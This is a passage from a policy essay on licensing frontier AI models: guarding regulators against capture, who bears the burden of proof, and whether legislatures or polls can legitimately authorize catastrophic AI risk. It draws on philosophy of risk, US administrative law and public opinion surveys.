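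The moat theory now looks weaker as an account of what the companies want. By 2025, Altman had turned against requiring approval before release, which would be strange if he still expected it to protect OpenAI. Ball, who opposes a central AI regulator, concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. He points out that many other groups could try to sway a regulator, including educators, lawyers and media companies whose livelihoods AI threatens. If they succeeded, the authority might refuse many useful systems without making a catastrophe less likely. Licensing could still protect large companies from competition, even if they don't want it.

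### What could make refusal more likely

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework would have imposed strict conflict-of-interest rules on the authority's staff. Such rules are worth having, but barring everyone who had worked for a frontier developer would exclude many of the people who understand the models. A more practical rule would bar examiners from cases involving a former employer and make them wait before taking a job with an applicant. The authority would have to pay examiners enough to accept those terms. It would also need ethics officers who know the industry, since one of Wei's interviewees said that the government reviewed conflicts of interest less rigorously in AI than in older fields.

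Outside evaluators could reduce the authority's dependence on the applicant's own tests, provided the applicant doesn't choose the evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, assign them to companies and help fund them through industry fees. An auditor who gave a harsh report would then be less likely to lose work to a more lenient competitor. The proposal's weakness is that the fee system would be voluntary, but Congress could use a licensing law to require companies to pay the fees and accept the assigned auditors.

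The federation prefers this arrangement partly because it thinks recent Supreme Court decisions will erode neutral oversight by independent agencies. If the federation is right, the independent body that Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in 2023 would be harder to create today.

The burden of proof may matter more than any of these safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, a joint proposal with the youth organization Encode Justice, would forbid authorization unless the developer can demonstrate that a system is safe and that its potential benefits outweigh its risks. Missing information would then count against the company, which could benefit from withholding it if officials had to prove danger instead. An understaffed authority could also refuse without winning a technical argument. Officials would still decide how much proof is enough, so a captured authority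 could accept weak evidence, but it would have to put that evidence on record, where a court or a later official could examine it.

None of this guarantees that an authority would refuse when it should. Without an authority, the developer alone decides whether to release its model, and it has more money at stake than any official. In the invented example, even the deferential authority stopped two dangerous models that companies would otherwise have released. Stopping two of 20 is still a poor result for a new agency. If Congress had also given licensed developers a liability shield, the agency could be worse than none, because companies would release the other 18 with less to lose by being careless.

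## Whether legislation can authorize the risk on the public's behalf

Even an authority that always refused when its standard told it to would leave some risk, and everyone alive would bear it. Supporters of licensing can argue that a democratic law makes this residual risk legitimate:

1. Nobody may impose a serious risk on other people without a justification they could reasonably be expected to accept.
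2. A developer cannot get individual consent from everyone its model might kill.
3. An elected legislature may settle such questions for its citizens.
4. A licensing law settles this one.
5. Therefore, the risk that remains under a license is legitimate.

The conclusion is broader than the premises support, because a legislature's right to decide for its own citizens does not give it a right to decide for anyone else. Some of the premises are also doubtful.

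### Justifying a risk to the person who bears it

In "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to have other people expose you to danger. Nobody could drive a car if this right were absolute, so Hansson allows exceptions when the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger one another, but they all benefit from being able to travel.

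Frontier AI fits this test badly. A few companies create the risk, and most of the people exposed to it impose no comparable risk in return, so they would have to benefit in other ways, such as through better medicine or cheaper services. Hansson's test also applies to each person separately, so a large total benefit is not enough. A farmer who never uses AI and lives in a country where new drugs arrive decades late might get nothing. The FRONTIER Act would still let a verifier approve a model if its anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk.

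John Oberdiek, an American legal philosopher, argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that a risk needs justifying even if no harm follows. Someone who lays traps across a field takes safe routes away from the people who might walk there, which reduces their control over their own lives even if they never step on a trap. Nobody can avoid the risk from a model that might kill everyone by moving away, as they could with a dangerous factory.

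A one-in-a-million risk burdens each person very little, so each person's complaint against it is small. But 8 billion people would have that complaint, and philosophers disagree about whether many small complaints add up to a large one.

The premise about individual consent is the hardest of the four to dispute, since nobody could build a road if everyone had a veto. But being unable to ask everyone does not by itself make it permissible to impose a risk on them. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient because the operation is in the patient's interest, but may not experiment on that patient. Something else has to take the place of consent, and a vote is only one candidate.

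### What a vote can settle

Thomas Christiano gives the best argument for deciding by vote in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). People disagree about what justice requires, and their judgments tend to favor their own interests. Christiano argues that when citizens have an equal say, each can see that the others treat them as an equal. A citizen who disobeys a law merely because it seems mistaken puts their own judgment above everyone else's. On this view, citizens would have a duty to respect their legislature's decision even if it accepted a foolish level of risk.

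Christiano holds that a legislature loses this authority when it violates the equality the authority rests on, for example by taking the vote away from some citizens. Real legislatures also fall short of equality. California has about 39 million people and Wyoming has fewer than 600,000, but each elects two senators, so a licensing law could pass even if the senators who represent most Americans voted against it. Every federal law has this defect, so it is a weak reason to object to a licensing law in particular.

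It is hard to show that any legislature has decided how much catastrophic risk to accept on the public's behalf. California's came closest when it passed SB 1047, which would have banned "unreasonable" risk, but the bill left companies and courts to decide what counted as unreasonable, and the governor vetoed it. The state later enacted SB 53, which does not prohibit any level of risk. The Sanders–Casar charter bill would settle whether anyone may build superintelligence, but it would leave the safety rules for all other advanced systems to a new department.

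Congress has passed none of the federal bills, but legislators who never voted on a risk have not accepted it on the public's behalf. Bills fail for many reasons, including a lack of committee time and disagreement among sponsors about state laws.

### A vague standard leaves the decision to an agency

American courts have two doctrines on how much Congress may leave an agency to decide, such as what "unsafe" means in an AI licensing law.

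Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may give an agency discretion as long as the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide it. The Supreme Court adopted this test in *J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928), and it is easy to pass. The Court has used the doctrine to strike down delegations to the executive branch in only two cases, both in 1935. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), it upheld a law that told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set air standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health". In 2025, six of the nine justices again declined to tighten the test, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*.

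Romney's phrase "sufficiently mitigated" would probably have survived under these precedents. But the Court also said in *Whitman* that Congress must give more guidance when it delegates more power, and the authority to license a technology that may reach every industry would be a lot of power. That would give a challenger an argument, but I would not expect it to win under current case law.

When Congress leaves the level of acceptable risk open, courts and agencies can end up setting it, as the benzene case shows. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down a federal limit on workers' exposure to benzene, which causes leukemia, because the agency had not first shown a "significant" risk. As an illustration, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly not significant,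 while a one-in-a-thousand chance from breathing gasoline vapors might be. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has since treated one in a thousand over a working life as a benchmark. Congress never voted on that number, which began as an example in an opinion that lacked a majority. Justice William Rehnquist would have struck down the underlying provision because he thought Congress had avoided the hard choice between workers' lives and the cost of protecting them.

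The other doctrine is the major questions doctrine, under which courts look for clear authorization from Congress when an agency claims a power of vast economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that the EPA could not use a little-used section of the Clean Air Act to shift the country's electricity generation away from coal. The doctrine makes it harder for officials to build an AI licensing system out of an old statute, as critics accused the Commerce Department of doing when it used export controls against Fable. The justices disagree about how far the doctrine applies to national security, so a challenge to such a system might still fail.

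Neither the major questions doctrine nor the nondelegation doctrine requires Congress to decide how much risk to accept. A statute that clearly created an AI licensing agency would satisfy the first, and a standard like "adequate protection of the public" would probably be intelligible enough to satisfy the second. The law would then be constitutional, but voters still would not know what chance of catastrophe their representatives had approved.

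Defenders of delegation can reply that no legislature could write the tests itself. In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), Christiano proposes that citizens choose society's aims and leave experts and officials to work out the means. This division is sensible, but deciding what chance of killing everyone is tolerable is a choice about aims. Experts can estimate the chance that a model will escape, but their training gives them no special authority to decide what chance is worth taking.

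Ball offers a different defense, comparing frontier AI governance to a constitution, which sets up ways to resolve disputes without specifying a goal. Legislators could similarly agree on a fair procedure and let it determine the limit. But under his proposal, competing private bodies would run much of the procedure. One question he would leave to the governance system is whether developers should release the weights of frontier models, which he calls a difficult matter of "both technocracy and politics." Voters cannot remove a private certifier that gets the politics wrong, as they can a legislator.

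Congress could delegate the technical work and keep the final decision. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill requires a joint resolution before a new definition of the covered systems takes effect. Congress could apply the same rule to a risk limit, so that an agency would propose and explain a number that took effect only if Congress voted for it. By contrast, the Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets a major rule take effect unless Congress passes a resolution against it, so legislators can avoid voting on the rule by doing nothing.

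### Evidence that voters cannot see

Voters cannot judge how dangerous AI models are if officials keep the evidence secret. The government classified its 2026 benchmark of AI hacking ability, and testing under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would be classified too. California exempts companies' summaries of internal risk from its public records law.

For its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), Verasight polled 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19, a week after the Commerce Department forced Fable off the market. It asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether "the model" was safe. Thirty percent chose the government, 14 percent chose Anthropic, and 56 percent said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Many of them had probably not followed the news, though even a careful reader could not have seen the government's evidence.

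The political theorist Dennis Thompson, in "Democratic Secrecy" (1999), accepts that governments must keep some secrets but argues that the public should be able to deliberate about which secrets to allow. By this argument, officials could hide the details of an AI test if a public law specified what kinds of details they could hide and who would check them.

Nuclear regulation is a fairly close precedent for disclosing a risk limit while keeping dangerous details secret. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withholds details of how reactors defend against attack, but in 1986 it published safety goals for reactor accidents. Under one of these goals, a plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of sudden accidental death that people nearby already face. An AI authority could likewise publish its limit, its estimate of a model's risk and how uncertain that estimate was, without describing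 any dangerous technique. Members of Congress with security clearances could examine the rest. Voters would still have to trust those members, but would at least know what level of risk the legislators had accepted.

### People with no vote in the decision

In "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007), the political theorist Robert Goodin asks who should belong to the group that makes a democratic decision. The natural answer, everyone the decision affects, can't be applied in advance because who is affected depends on what the group decides. Goodin concludes that the group should include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which for many questions means nearly the whole world.

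Giving people everywhere a say seems excessive for an ordinary national law, but much less so for a law permitting a model that could kill everyone. Christiano, who is more cautious about democracy across borders, thinks people have a claim to an equal say when they share a common world and have roughly equal stakes in it. People in different countries seldom meet that condition, but the risk of extinction gives them similar stakes because they could all die.

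Californians make up about half a percent of humanity, so about 39 of the 8,000 expected deaths in the one-in-a-million example would be in California. SB 53 counts foreign victims, since its threshold of more than 50 deaths and serious injuries applies wherever people live. This is better than ignoring them, but it doesn't give them any say.

The best argument for letting California decide gives it good reason to restrict the risk, but does not show that it can permit the risk on behalf of people in India or Brazil. No world legislature exists, and if California had to wait for one, the companies would go on deciding alone, though they answer to fewer people than the California Legislature does.

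Goodin suggests second-best remedies for people who cannot get a vote, including limits on what a group may do to outsiders and compensation for harm. International law has related provisions. The Espoo Convention of 1991 requires a country planning a nuclear plant that might harm its neighbors to notify them and let their public comment, but it gives them no veto. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. Under a 1972 treaty on space objects, the launching country must pay for damage on the ground even if it was not at fault. The Soviet Union agreed to pay Canada 3 million Canadian dollars after a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite broke up over Canadian territory. Compensation would help after a regional AI disaster but not after an extinction, so limits are the more relevant remedy.

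American voters seem moderately open to working with other countries on AI. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, found that 55 percent favored international coordination and 26 percent opposed it. Far more, 86 percent, wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

Future people are harder to represent than living children, whose parents can vote with them in mind. People born into a world damaged by an AI disaster would have an ordinary complaint against those who caused it. But if the disaster kills everyone, no one will be born afterward, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can wrong people who never exist. Even without treating these possible people as excluded voters, one can think extinction would be terrible because it would end human history.

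Wales created a commissioner in 2015 to speak for future generations. The commissioner can review public bodies' decisions and make recommendations but cannot block anything. An AI authority could have a similar official, who would have to guess what future people want. Younger voters are not necessarily more cautious than older ones. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 50 percent of voters under 35 preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models over voluntary review, compared with 65 percent of all voters.

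### Whether a majority may gamble with everyone

People who lose a vote on taxes can try to reverse it at the next election, but there would be no next election if a majority voted to permit a risk of extinction and the disaster happened. If a majority has no right to take away a minority's vote, it presumably also has no right to take a large chance of killing that minority.

The philosopher Lara Buchak adds a reason for caution in "Taking Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance" (2017). Reasonable people differ in how much risk they will accept, and someone choosing for strangers doesn't know how much those strangers would accept. Buchak argues that the person choosing should therefore adopt the most risk-avoidant attitude that is still reasonable. If she is right, a majority of voters who are willing to gamble would have no right to impose that preference on more cautious voters.

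If this objection were an absolute rule, governments could do very little, because they would have to refuse every conceivable chance of catastrophe. They already run laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and some keep nuclear weapons. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy thought the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis had been between one in three and even. Kennedy took that gamble without a vote, though the fact that he did so does not make it legitimate.

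The objection to legislative authorization is more plausible as a limit on how much risk an ordinary majority can authorize. Normal legislation might be enough to authorize a one-in-a-million-billion chance of catastrophe, but it should not be enough for a one-in-a-hundred chance. For risks in between, legislators could require broader agreement, as the US Constitution does for amendments, which normally need two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and three-quarters of the states. A supermajority requirement would protect a cautious minority from a reckless majority, but it would also let that minority deny everyone else the technology's benefits.

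### A ban or pause also needs authorization

Opponents of a ban or pause can also appeal to consent, since sick people who would have lived if a medical model had come out a year earlier did not consent to the delay. According to the AI Policy Institute, skeptics of regulation argue that AI is already speeding up drug discovery and giving more people access to legal and medical expertise, and that premature rules would give up those gains and help China.

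The size of this cost can be compared with the risk. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent 1 percent of those deaths, and that a pause delays this by a year:

0.01 × 60,000,000 = 600,000 deaths

600,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.000075

On expected deaths alone, the pause is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of killing everyone by more than about 1 in 13,000. Both the 1 percent and the one-year delay are invented, and the calculation leaves out the loss of future generations. But it shows that a pause could cause many more deaths than it prevents if the danger is small enough. Most of these deaths would also occur outside the United States, among people who can't vote there.

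A ban or pause therefore does need authorization, but that doesn't mean the two sides start from the same position. On Hansson's account, the developer has to justify exposing people to danger, while patients have no comparable right to make the developer build a particular machine. Opponents of a ban can fairly answer that it stops a willing company from helping patients, which goes beyond failing to help them. But a drug regulator does the same when it keeps a promising medicine off the market, and most people accept that a legislature may give it this power.

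A legislature can also lift a pause that turns out to be a mistake. Lifting it would not bring back the people who died in the meantime, but nobody could reverse a policy that led to extinction. This difference favors a pause when the two dangers are close in size, although legislators still have to estimate the harm a pause would do.

In a March survey of 1,000 registered voters, 43 percent thought limited regulation of AI companies was a bigger risk than strict rules that might let countries like China take the lead (Napolitan News Service, 2026). Another 33 percent were more worried about strict rules, and 23 percent were not sure.

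### What polls show about approval and pace

Since no legislature has clearly authorized the risk, one might look to opinion polls instead. On the pace of AI, they agree closely:

- Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found in February that 63 percent of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent thought the pace was about right and 2 percent thought it was too slow.
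- Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults on September 24–28. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Eight percent thought it was developing too slowly.

A September poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In August, Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reported 72 percent support for pausing or slowing development to evaluate each model release more carefully. Support was 78 percent among the people who used AI most often, so unfamiliarity with the technology doesn't explain the result.

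Pollsters have also asked about rules and approval before release. The table includes a question from Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025).

| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July 30–August 4, 2025 | 1,509 adults | A temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% favor, 16% oppose |
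| AI Policy Institute, June 10–11, 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Required or voluntary government review of the most capable models | 65% required, 22% voluntary |
| AI Policy Institute, same survey | Same | Formal review, like that for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% formal review, 20% light touch |
| Verasight, June 18–19, 2026 | 1,690 adults | Review of the most powerful systems by independent evaluators before deployment | 89% support, 12% oppose |
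| Verasight, same survey | Same | Federal authority to block a release if the system "is found to pose a risk" | 81% support, 19% oppose |

These are large majorities, and Republicans and Democrats were only two points apart when the AI Policy Institute asked about a formal review before release. But the percentages depend on the answers offered. Verasight's 89 percent comes from a question that listed only degrees of support and opposition. When the same survey asked who should have the final say in safety disputes and allowed unsure as an answer, 49 percent chose the government, 15 percent chose the companies and 35 percent were unsure.

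Support for a ban depends even more on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between no regulation and temporarily banning systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. They preferred the ban by 63 percent to 17. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, they preferred the standards to the same ban by 66 percent to 21. The institute recruited respondents from online opt-in panels, which are less reliable than random samples, but that would not explain such a large difference between two questions in one survey.

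### Why support for regulation is not consent

People who support AI licensing have agreed that someone should check the models, but they have not agreed to whatever danger remains afterward. Similarly, a voter who wants pilots to be licensed has not agreed to board a plane with a known fault. None of the questions in the table includes a probability of catastrophe.

Some of the questions even suggest that no serious danger would remain. The AI Policy Institute described mandatory standards as including guardrails to prevent people from using AI to create bioweapons and AI from evading human control, so a respondent could reasonably assume that the guardrails would work. In the invented testing example from the discussion of researchers' licensing schemes, about 1 in 380 models that passed would still cause a catastrophe if released. Voters might have answered differently if the institute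 had told them that a similar risk could remain.

Verasight asked about blocking a system "found to pose a risk," which, taken literally, covers almost every powerful model. Its respondents may have meant a serious risk, but the result does not support a law that lets officials approve a seriously risky model because its benefits are larger. Eighty-two percent of the AI Policy Institute's respondents agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control of it. Agree-or-disagree questions tend to overstate agreement, but if the figure is even roughly right, many supporters of regulation want the danger dealt with before such AI is built.

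The majorities disappear when pollsters ask about the trade-off itself. Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in May 2026 and found that 35 percent agreed that the benefits outweigh the risks, 37 percent disagreed and 27 percent did neither. Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey of national security professionals that asked a rarer kind of question. A majority placed the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The respondents were a specialized group, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey, but one might expect national security professionals to care about staying ahead of China.

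People can also support regulation without trusting whoever would do it. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63 percent of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. In the AP-NORC survey, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well. In Christiano's view, public doubt about a government's competence does not take away its authority. But it would be strange to treat people's support for a law as consent to risks they doubt the government can control.

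A pollster could ask whether officials should license a model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, given some stated benefit. The answers would be hard to interpret, because people find very small probabilities difficult to judge and often respond to how frightening the outcome is. A group of randomly chosen citizens who spent several weekends questioning experts might give more considered answers. Legislators could use those answers when they set a limit on the risk, though people outside the group would still not have consented to it.
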